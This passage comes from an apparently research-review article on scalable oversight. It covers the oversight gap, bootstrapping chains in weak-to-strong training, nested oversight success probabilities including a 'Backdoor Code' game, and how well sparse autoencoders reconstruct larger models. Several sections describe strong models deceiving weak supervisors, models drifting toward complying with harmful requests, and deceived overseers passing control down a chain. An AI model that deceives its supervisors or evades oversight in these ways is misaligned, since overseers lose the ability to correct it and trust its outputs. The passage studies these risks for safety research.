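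They also checked whether the incentive changes with the strong model's skill. In all four versions of debate, more skilled models gained more from defending the truth. In consultancy the slopes ranged from −7.2 to 6.8, with no consistent direction. Each slope is based on only five versions of the strong side, and the researchers describe the experiment as a small demonstration. They suggest reporting the worst scores as well as the average, because even one dangerous answer that gets past the judge could do great harm, and an average may hide it.

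### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

An oversight method can fall behind as the number of cases grows, even if it works equally well on every case that reaches it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes both amounts from oversight capacity, which covers people's understanding of the process as well as the staff and tools available to control it. A company may leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence.

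Suppose AI systems write 1,000 changes to a company's code every week. Reviewers have time to check 400 of them, and they catch 80% of the faults in those. If faults are spread evenly, they catch 32% of all faults. If the number of changes doubles and the reviewers still check 400, that share drops to 16%, even though they still catch 80% of the faults in the changes they check. A better method that caught 90% of those faults would raise the share only to 18%.

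Debate studies measure the 80% in this example, and weak-to-strong experiments don't count cases at all. Chan and colleagues expect automating AI research to widen the gap in some ways and narrow it in others. Automated researchers produce more work to check, and companies may employ fewer people who understand it. But AI systems leave detailed records that people can audit, automation could free researchers' time for review, and better monitoring tools could make that review easier.

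They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions, and how many faults in AI-written work are found only after review. The last measure would come closest to showing whether oversight keeps pace in practice, but they say it also takes the most effort to collect.

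## Do several small steps recover more than one large step?

Several small steps recover more than one large step as long as each closes about the same share of its gap as the large step would. Experiments with chess puzzles support this, but in a 2026 study of mathematical reasoning, chains of models did slightly worse than single large steps. A chain also has more ways to fail, because every step has to work.

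In the approach researchers call bootstrapping, people would first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a more capable one, and so on.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Let each model's ceiling be $D$ points above the previous one's, and let each student close a fraction $f$ of the distance between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling. If student $i-1$ fell $d_{i-1}$ points short of its ceiling, the next student faces a gap of $d_{i-1} + D$ and leaves a share $1-f$ of it:

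$$d_i = (1-f)(d_{i-1} + D)$$

If the first supervisor performs at its own ceiling, $d_0$ is 0 and the shortfall after $n$ steps is

$$d_n = \frac{D(1-f)}{f}\left[1-(1-f)^n\right]$$

As $n$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the shortfall approaches $D(1-f)/f$. At that level, each student outscores its supervisor by $D$ points, the same amount the ceiling rises at each step.

With $f = 0.5$ and $D = 10$, five steps leave about 9.7 points unrecovered, while a single jump across the same 50 points leaves 25. Over the whole gap, PGR is 0.81 for the five steps and 0.5 for the jump. Ten steps of 5 points leave only about 5 points unrecovered.

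This calculation assumes equal steps, a constant fraction and errors that do not accumulate. Unequal steps are easy to allow for, and a large step reduces the final result most when it comes last, because no later student can make up for it. The assumption about errors is harder to defend. It means that a student learns as much from a supervisor that was itself weakly supervised as from an equally accurate one trained on correct labels.

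The fraction may also fall as models grow. The table compares a constant fraction of 0.5 with one that drops by 0.1 at each step.

| Step | Shortfall of a single jump, fraction 0.5 | Shortfall of a chain, fraction 0.5 | Falling fraction | Shortfall of a chain with the falling fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 9.4 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
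| 5 | 25 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 25.8 |

When the fraction falls, the shortfall no longer levels off. The chain still leaves a smaller shortfall than a direct jump to the fifth model, which would leave 45 points at that model's fraction of 0.1. The last student in a chain has a narrower gap to close than a student that jumps directly, so the chain can do worse only if its last student closes a smaller share of its gap than the direct student does.

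### Why chess favours small steps

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles with two intermediate models. The original supervisor labelled puzzles for the first intermediate model, which labelled puzzles for the second, which labelled them for the final student. As the gap between supervisor and student widened, the student's accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping but levelled off when the original supervisor labelled puzzles for the final student directly. Bootstrapping improved PGR most for the larger students.

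Small steps help in two ways in chess, where PGR falls as the gap widens. Suppose a model closes 0.4 of a small gap but only 0.1 of a 30-point gap. A single jump then leaves 27 points unrecovered, while three 10-point steps leave about 12. A single jump that closed 0.4 of the gap would leave 18. So 9 of the 15 points gained come from the higher fraction on small steps, and the other 6 come from later students making up for earlier shortfalls.

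In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR in those settings rose or stayed roughly constant as the gap widened. But according to the recurrence, bootstrapping should help even when PGR is constant. Three steps at a PGR of 0.5 each should raise PGR over the whole gap from 0.5 to 0.71.

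Such a gain could go unnoticed in reward modelling, because three steps at a fraction of 0.1 would raise PGR only to 0.19, which adds about one percentage point of accuracy on the widest gaps in that experiment. The language result is harder to reconcile with the arithmetic. Intermediate students are smaller than the final one, and smaller students recovered less on those tasks, which would explain part of the difference. Students may also learn less from a supervisor that was itself weakly supervised.

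PGR also fell with weaker supervisors in Liu and Alahi's image experiment, so small steps might help there, but Liu and Alahi did not test a chain of them.

### Chess again, with open models

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) repeated the chess comparison with Qwen3 models. The first supervisor has 0.6 billion parameters and solves only 6.9% of the puzzles. The paper also tested a filter, a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether the supervisor's move is correct. The student trains only on the moves that the filter rates most likely to be correct.

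| Training labels | 4-billion student | 8-billion student | 14-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, one step | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered, chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered, one step | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered, chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

With unfiltered labels, the chain raises PGR from 0.69 to 0.79 for the 4-billion-parameter student and from 0.94 to 0.97 for the largest. Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the largest student gains little, because the single jump had left it only 1.9 points below its ceiling. All the models scored 0% before training, so much of the training probably taught them the required answer format, which a poor supervisor can teach almost as well as a good one.

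With the filter, the chain's advantage grows from 1.5 points to 4.1 as the students get larger, and the last student scores 8 points above its supposed ceiling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter favours easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students, and sometimes keeps a stronger move than the one the dataset marks as correct, so the ceiling is too low.

The filtered chain does not test weak supervision alone, because the filter learns from correct answers to other puzzles of the same kind. The filter therefore adds information about what is correct to the chain, which may be why errors did not build up.

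### A chain that didn't help

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on mathematics problems. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and gets feedback from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each word or word fragment. The first teacher, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on correct answers through reinforcement learning, scored 39.8%. It either taught a larger student directly or began a chain in which each student taught the next.

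All eight chains they tried ended below the direct jump. With the standard method, the results were:

| Student's parameters | Direct from the smallest teacher | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0% to 71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones in every comparison, though each result comes from a single run.

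The recurrence breaks down at the 3-billion-parameter student. Reinforcement learning on correct answers gives ceilings of 63.6% for the 1.5-billion model and 73.6% for the 3-billion one. In the first step of the chain, the 1.5-billion student reached 53.0%, closing 0.55 of its gap. In the second step, the 3-billion student went from a floor of 53.0% to 60.4%, closing only 0.36. If the fraction had stayed at 0.55, the 3-billion student would have reached about 64% and beaten the direct jump, which closed 0.64 of a wider gap.

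So a supervisor's score doesn't determine how much its student learns. Another experiment in the study tested this directly with a 7-billion-parameter student. The student reached 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 63.6%, but only 73.8% with a partly trained 3-billion-parameter teacher that scored 66.0%. Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has new abilities to pass on, and that each link in the chain may narrow what the next student can learn from the original expert.

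The chain also did no better than the direct jump. The 14-billion-parameter student's ceiling is about 87%, so its PGR was roughly 0.80 with the direct jump and 0.78 with the chain. Both are higher than the 3-billion student's 0.64 under the same teacher, so PGR rose with student size, as it did on OpenAI's language tasks. But the 14-billion student already scored roughly 72% before distillation, which accounts for most of its lead over the teacher.

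How the student learns may matter too. When students first copied the smallest teacher's written solutions and then switched to on-policy training, they lost 6.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 15.7 at 7 billion and 19.4 at 14 billion. Copying did more harm when the gap between teacher and student was wider, similar to OpenAI's chess experiment, where students trained directly on the supervisor's moves. Small steps might help more when students learn by copying, but Bao and colleagues did not test chains that rely on it.

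### What else passes down the chain

Adding an intermediate model may affect deception as well as capability. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) studies whether a strong model deceives its weak supervisor in areas the supervisor doesn't know about. It reports that putting an intermediate model between a weak supervisor and the open model Mistral-7B improved performance and consistently reduced this deception. The intermediate model probably helps because it knows some of what the weak one doesn't, which leaves the strong model fewer areas in which to deceive.

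*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports a less encouraging result from trying to pass on a concept from a weak model without also passing on its lower accuracy. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as an intermediate step before GPT-4o mini reduced the accuracy loss somewhat, but GPT-4o mini still lost too much.

Models can also drift over many rounds when the original teacher is safe. Abdel Sadek (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families on their own safe answers, with an additional harmless cue, and used each trained model as the teacher for the next round. The models complied with more kinds of harmful request over successive rounds. This also happened with some harmless training prompts. The experiment doesn't test bootstrapping, because there was no capability gap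 to cross, but it shows that a fault can grow as each model trains the next.

The recurrence can include such faults. If every link adds 2 points of new error that later students correct at the usual rate, the limit in the example rises from 10 points to 14. If later students copy the new errors exactly, these new errors total 10 points after five links and 40 after twenty, and they keep growing without limit.

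### When every link has to hold

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* applies the idea to oversight rather than training. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If it succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer in the next step. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* counts the chain as a success only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply:

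$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here $p_j$ is the overseer's chance of winning step $j$, which the Elo formula gives. Suppose that a point of general ability adds one point to both the overseer's and the overseen system's game ratings. If $n$ equal steps cover a general gap of $\Delta$ points, the formula becomes

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - h)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

where $h$ is the overseer's head start, or how many rating points it leads by when both sides are equally capable. More steps make each one easier to win, but there are more of them to lose. The best number of steps is the one that makes $P(n)$ largest, and the researchers found it by trying every number from 1 to 20. The table applies the formula to an 800-point gap.

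| Steps | No head start | Head start of 400 | Head start of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

If the overseer has no head start, a single step is best, though it is unlikely to succeed. A single step is also best when the game favours the overseen system, because splitting the gap then adds more games that the overseer will probably lose. With a very large head start, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta \ln(10)/400$, or about one for every 174 points of the gap.

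One step is also enough in two cases where the rating curves are flat. If the overseer already plays as well as the game allows, replacing it with a more capable system does not improve oversight. If the target is so weak at the game that its rating is at the minimum, the intermediate systems are no easier to oversee than the target.

The researchers then used the lines fitted to their four games to estimate the success of the best chain across a 400-point gap.

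| Game | Estimated success at 400 points | Best number of steps as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Rises to two, then returns to one |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Rises |

In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a program and an overseer looks for it. The overseer starts with an advantage, but the model hiding the fault gains more from general ability, so extra steps help only until that model catches up.

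These estimates already use the best number of steps, and they generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge can win half of the debates by guessing, and its success rate levels off at about 50%. If guessing counts as 0 and perfect judgement as 1, a success rate of 51.7% is a recovered fraction of about 0.03.

### A bounded shortfall with shrinking odds

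The two calculations can describe the same chain, for example one with steps of 10 points on an open-ended scale, a gap-closed fraction of 0.5, and an invented 95% chance that oversight holds at each link.

| Steps | Shortfall of a single jump | Shortfall of the chain | Chance that every link holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| 5 | 25 | 9.7 | 77% |
| 10 | 50 | 10.0 | 60% |
| 20 | 100 | 10.0 | 36% |

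As links are added, the shortfall stays at 10 points, but the chance that every link holds keeps falling. In the recurrence, later students make up most of the loss from a poor step, but in nested oversight a failed step is final, because a system that has deceived its overseer goes on to oversee the next one. A developer worried about lost accuracy would therefore choose many small steps, while one worried about deception would have to weigh the benefit of each extra step against the risk it adds. To keep a 90% chance that all 20 links in a chain hold, each link would have to hold 99.5% of the time.

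Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links are independent. If one shared weakness decided every outcome, five links that each hold 95% of the time would all hold together 95% of the time, not 77%. The researchers warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or shrink. Their games tested only single steps.

They also point out that developers may have to repeat the whole process. If each chain had a 1% chance of failing, each failure were permanent and developers ran a new chain every month, the chance of still being in control would drop to 50% after about 69 months.

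## Do reconstructions recover a smaller share of larger models?

With sparsity held fixed, an autoencoder of a given size appears to recover a smaller share of a larger model. In 2024 OpenAI compared autoencoders on a series of models built like GPT-4 and found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error. The most common score, loss recovered, can stay close to 1 even when the share falls, because it is measured against such a poor baseline. Newer studies cover other models, but some change the sparsity or the training text along with the model, which makes their scores hard to compare.

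### How an autoencoder rebuilds activations

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory that a model stores many more concepts than the vector has entries, so most entries respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing by describing each vector as a sum of a few patterns, called latents, from a large dictionary.

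The autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* works as follows:

1. It shifts and rescales the activation vector so that every vector has the same length.
2. An encoder gives each latent a score for how strongly it is present.
3. The autoencoder keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero.
4. A decoder multiplies each remaining latent's pattern by its score and adds the results. The sum is the reconstruction.

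Training reduces the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original. The two main settings are the number of latents, $n$, also called the width, and the number active on each token, $k$, which sets the sparsity.

The simplest score is the *normalised error*. It divides the squared error of the reconstruction by the squared error of always guessing the average activations. *Variance explained* is what remains:

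$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{normalised error}$$

Normalised error also gives a recovered fraction, with the average activations as the floor and a perfect copy as the ceiling. An error of 0.30 means that the autoencoder has recovered 0.70 of the variance. Loss recovered, defined earlier, measures how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction.

The two scores can disagree. In GPT-2 small, activations at the first position of a text are usually more than ten times larger than those at later positions. Their reconstructions have very low normalised error, but using them in place of the original activations harms the model's predictions more than doing so at any other position. Researchers therefore tend to report both scores, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still does.

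### How 98.2% of the loss can equal 10% of the compute

OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. The activations came from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder's reconstruction, mentioned earlier, scored 98.2% on loss recovered but left GPT-4 performing like a model trained with 10% of its compute.

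A simple calculation shows how the two figures are related. The most common scaling laws are power laws, in which loss falls as a fixed power of size, data or compute (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*). OpenAI has not published the values for GPT-4, so suppose for illustration that loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. A model with a tenth of the compute then has a loss about 12% higher, since $10^{0.05} \approx 1.12$.

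Suppose also that the intact model's loss is 1.5 and that deleting the activations raises it to 11.7, a gap of 10.2. A reconstruction that recovers 98.2% of the gap leaves the loss 0.18 higher than the intact model's. That is a 12% increase, so the model using the reconstruction performs like one with a tenth of the compute. The table gives the same calculation for other scores.

| Loss recovered | Loss with the reconstruction | Increase over the intact model | Compute-equivalent |
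|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.01 | 34% | 0.3% |
| 98.2% | 1.68 | 12% | 10% |
| 99% | 1.60 | 6.8% | 27% |
| 99.5% | 1.55 | 3.4% | 51% |
| 99.9% | 1.51 | 0.7% | 87% |

Almost the whole useful range of compute-equivalents corresponds to scores between 98% and 100%, because deleting the activations raises the loss so much. If the floor were a very simple language model with a loss of 4.0, the same reconstruction would score 93%.

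The compute-equivalent depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a 12% higher loss would correspond to about a third of the compute. Real loss curves also flatten toward a minimum, because even a perfect model can't fully predict text. Near that minimum, a small increase in loss can correspond to an even larger drop in compute than the table suggests.

In the same illustration, the loss recovered can stay constant while the compute-equivalent falls. Suppose a new model has 100 times the compute of the first. Its intact loss is 1.19, and deleting the activations still gives a loss of 11.7. If the loss recovered stays at 98.2%, the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.19, which is now 16% of the intact loss. The compute-equivalent falls from 10% to about 5%. To keep it at 10%, the loss recovered would have to rise to 98.6%, a difference that would be barely visible on many graphs.

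The reconstruction of the larger model recovers a smaller share of the model it came from, but it is still much better in absolute terms. It performs like a model with about five times the first model's full compute.

### The error floor for GPT-4

OpenAI also measured how the error changes with width and sparsity. For autoencoders on GPT-4, the researchers fitted this formula for the normalised error:

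$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider. The second does not contain $n$, so extra latents can't reduce it.

With 32 active latents, $\ln k$ is 3.466. Substituting this gives

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The floor is therefore about 0.20. At 16 million latents, the first term is about 0.10, so the total is about 0.30. The table converts the formula's results into variance explained.

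| Latents | Variance explained, 32 active | Variance explained, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131 thousand | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 million | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 1 billion | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 32 active latents, the recovered share of the variance can't exceed 0.80 on this fit. An autoencoder with 16 million latents has reached 0.70, and making it 64 times wider would add only 0.05. Using more active latents raises this limit only slightly.

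The 0.70 is the formula's prediction, not a measurement. The formula describes autoencoders trained until their error stops improving, and OpenAI did not train the 16-million-latent one for that long because it would have taken too much compute. That autoencoder's real error was probably higher.

The floor surprised the researchers, because a large enough autoencoder can copy any vector perfectly. In the extreme case it would have one latent for every possible vector, which would explain nothing. They included a floor because the formula fitted the data much better with it. They explain the floor by saying that activations contain both structured and unstructured components, and that an autoencoder makes very slow progress on the unstructured part. When they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2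 small, whose activations have the same number of dimensions.

If this is right, some of the missing variance may be noise that doesn't need to be recovered, and the variance explained would understate how much useful content the autoencoder has captured. The compute-equivalent is a check on this because it measures only what matters for predicting text. If using the reconstruction makes a model predict text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, something useful has clearly been lost, though some of the loss may come from stopping the autoencoder's training early.

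The floor on reconstruction error probably limits the other scores too. On GPT-2 small, at constant sparsity, the increase in the language model's loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error. If the same relation holds for GPT-4, where the researchers were less confident in their runs, the loss can't return to the intact model's level because the reconstruction error can't reach zero.

The measurements may also overstate how well the autoencoders reconstruct activations. OpenAI used passages of only 64 tokens, and activations were harder to reconstruct at later tokens. The researchers suspect that activations carry more features as the model reads more text. They add that 64 tokens may be too few to elicit GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

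### Larger models need wider autoencoders

OpenAI trained autoencoders on language models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. All the autoencoders used 32 active latents and the same relative depth in the network. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their scaling exponent was worse, so each extra latent helped less. So if the autoencoder's width stays fixed while the language model grows, the recovered share of the variance falls. The width also has to grow faster for a larger model to achieve the same improvement.

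The paper shows this result as a graph and does not list the exponents, but two exponents given elsewhere in it suggest how large the effect might be. Halving the reducible part of the error takes about 14 times as many latents with the approximate exponent of −0.26 for GPT-2 small, and about 70 times as many with the −0.163 from the GPT-4 formula. This comparison is rough because the two exponents come from separate fits and from models of different design.

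The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows faster than its number of latents, $n$. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, and the encoder has to compare every token with every latent, so compute grows as about $n^{1.65}$. Fully training an autoencoder with 71 times as many latents would therefore take about 1,100 times as much compute. The researchers expect the token requirement to grow faster at some point, which would make this an underestimate.

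Mudide and colleagues try to reduce this compute by splitting the autoencoder into smaller experts and sending each activation vector to one of them. On GPT-2 small, their design often reached the same error with about a tenth of the compute, but it needed more latents in total, partly because several experts learned the same feature. A tenfold reduction is useful but small compared with a factor of 1,100.

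OpenAI's comparison uses 32 active features for every model. This is fair in that 32 features are equally easy for a person to read whatever the size of the model. But it may be unfair to larger models, because their activation vectors are longer and the same 32 features have to summarise more. GPT-2 small has one active feature for every 24 entries, while Gemma 2 2B would have one for every 72. If $k$, the number of active features, grew with the model, the recovered share might fall less, but the explanation for every token would be longer.

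### A comparison that found the opposite

*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were easier to reconstruct. The study tested existing autoencoders for three open models on short prompts about subjects such as months and chemical elements.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
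| Parameters | 70 million | 124 million | 2.2 billion |
| Latents | 32,768 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Squared error, prompts about months | 471 | 58 | 44 |
| Share of latents active | 0.00026% | 0.0039% | 0.03% |

The table gives the errors for the smallest shift in an experiment in which the researchers slightly shifted the active features. The result can't settle the question because the autoencoders also differed widely in sparsity. Gemma's used its latents about 115 times as often as Pythia's (last row). If the percentages describe an average token, they correspond to about 20 active latents for Gemma, 1.3 for GPT-2 and fewer than 0.1 for Pythia, so Pythia's autoencoder would have had no active latents on most tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute the poorer reconstructions to higher sparsity.

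Sparsity has a large effect even over a much smaller range. By OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, an autoencoder with 131 thousand latents recovers 0.58 of the variance with 32 active latents and 0.66 with 128. Getting the same gain from width alone would take about 2.4 million latents, almost 19 times as many.

There is no obvious sparsity to use for comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the pressure towards sparsity and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and unexplained variance, with no bend in the curve to mark the right number of features for a model. Researchers therefore have to choose the number themselves or compare whole curves.

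Three other factors affect the comparison by Sun and colleagues. They report raw squared error, which, unlike normalised error, depends on the scale of a model's activations. The autoencoders for Pythia and GPT-2 read the last layer, while the one for Gemma reads layer 19 of 26, and in OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small, the error varied considerably between layers. The sparsity penalty used in training also differed among the three autoencoders, which they list as a limitation.

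### Whether people can understand the recovered part

A good reconstruction is useful for oversight only if people can tell what the active latents mean. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed scoring explanations automatically. One language model writes an explanation of when a feature is active, another uses it to predict the feature's activity, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activity.

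*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* argues that this score mostly rewards explanations for covering every case in which the feature is active, and penalizes them little for covering too much. For example, one feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored well. The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become more specific and a broad explanation is wrong more often. If researchers also use wider autoencoders for larger models, comparing these scores across model sizes could therefore make the larger models' features look better understood than they are.

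OpenAI's researchers tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small. They described each latent by the short sequences of words that activate it, and simulated the latents' activity from these descriptions alone. They then rebuilt GPT-2's activations from the simulated latents and measured how well it predicted text. This test counts only the part of the model that the descriptions explain. GPT-2 still predicted text better than a model that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words, and wider and sparser autoencoders did better than narrower ones.

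OpenAI did not run this test on GPT-4, but its latents seem harder to interpret. Most latents for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen examples, while a large share of the activity of GPT-4's latents did not yet have a single clear meaning. Some of GPT-4's latents were also more complex, responding to the same idea in several languages or to technical concepts such as algebraic rings. Descriptions based on short word sequences would miss many of these. The part of GPT-4 that people can understand is therefore smaller than its 10% compute-equivalent suggests, but OpenAI did not measure by how much.

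### Newer autoencoders for larger models

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, provide the set of autoencoders best suited to measuring the effect of model size. They trained them on Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. For each model, they chose four layers at about the same relative depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%) and trained autoencoders with these settings:

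- **Width:** about 16 thousand, 64 thousand, 256 thousand or 1 million latents.
- **Target for active latents:** 10, 50 or 150 on an average token.

They also scaled each model's activations to the same average size and used the same learning rate throughout. This removes most of the differences that make it hard to compare Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Researchers can use the same width and target for all five models and plot variance explained, loss recovered and compute-equivalent against model size. The largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, a wider range than in most of the weak-to-strong experiments.

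Such a plot would show how the recovered share changes when the model grows and the autoencoder stays the same size. It can also show what happens when both grow. For example, going from 16 thousand latents on the 270-million-parameter model to 1 million on the 27-billion-parameter one makes the autoencoder about 64 times wider and the model 100 times larger. If the recovered share still fell, widening the autoencoder at that rate would not be enough to maintain it. The largest width is still well below the 16 million latents that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

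After the usual training, McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of these autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. This should raise the loss recovered more than the variance explained, so the finetuned autoencoders need separate treatment. A graph that mixed them with ordinary ones would show a trend unrelated to model size.

Very high scores on newer models can come from narrow tests. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a variance explained of about 0.996 or higher for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with the 0.70 that OpenAI's formula gives for GPT-4 with 32 active latents. But its autoencoders used 219 to 301 active latents on average. They also trained on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens from a few spatial-reasoning tasks, whereas OpenAI's trained on 40 billion tokens. Each had 114,688 latents, or one for about every three or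 four training tokens. The score shows that an autoencoder can represent a small set of similar texts almost perfectly, but it is weak evidence of how much of the model the autoencoder would recover on ordinary text.

For the largest commercial models, the published evidence is mostly about missing features. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but only 12 million were ever active. Mudide and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the model probably has orders of magnitude more features than the autoencoder found. The estimate is consistent with OpenAI's finding that larger models need wider autoencoders, but it doesn't give a recovered share to compare with the 98.2% for GPT-4.

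### Rebuilding more than one layer

All the scores so far come from replacing the activations at one point in the network. To follow a model's reasoning from start to finish, researchers need to replace many layers. A *transcoder*, a variant of the autoencoder designed for this, learns to imitate what a layer computes from its input, so a chain of transcoders can replace much of the model.

Errors can then add up across layers. Suppose each replaced layer adds 1% of the original loss. With the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, replacing one layer leaves a model equivalent to one trained with 82% of the compute. Replacing 30 layers raises the loss by 30% and leaves the equivalent of only 0.5% of the compute. Larger models tend to have more layers, so even if the share recovered at each layer stayed constant, the share recovered for the whole model could shrink. Real errors might partly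 cancel or make one another worse.

Cross-layer transcoders reduce duplication between layers by letting one latent contribute to the output of several layers. Their number of parameters rises with the square of the number of layers, so they take much more compute to train for larger models. McDougall and colleagues trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the other three, they trained a related autoencoder that covers just four layers. The most complete reconstructions therefore exist only for models with at most 1 billion parameters, and a comparison up to 27 billion must use the partial ones.

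The gap matters because some abilities appear only in large models, which Google DeepMind (2025) gives as a reason for covering the whole Gemma 3 family. An average over ordinary text can easily miss such abilities. If a feature is active on one token in a million and leaving it out doubles the model's loss on that token, the average loss rises by about 0.0001%. The loss recovered would not change in any digit researchers normally report, even if that feature were the one a safety team was looking for.
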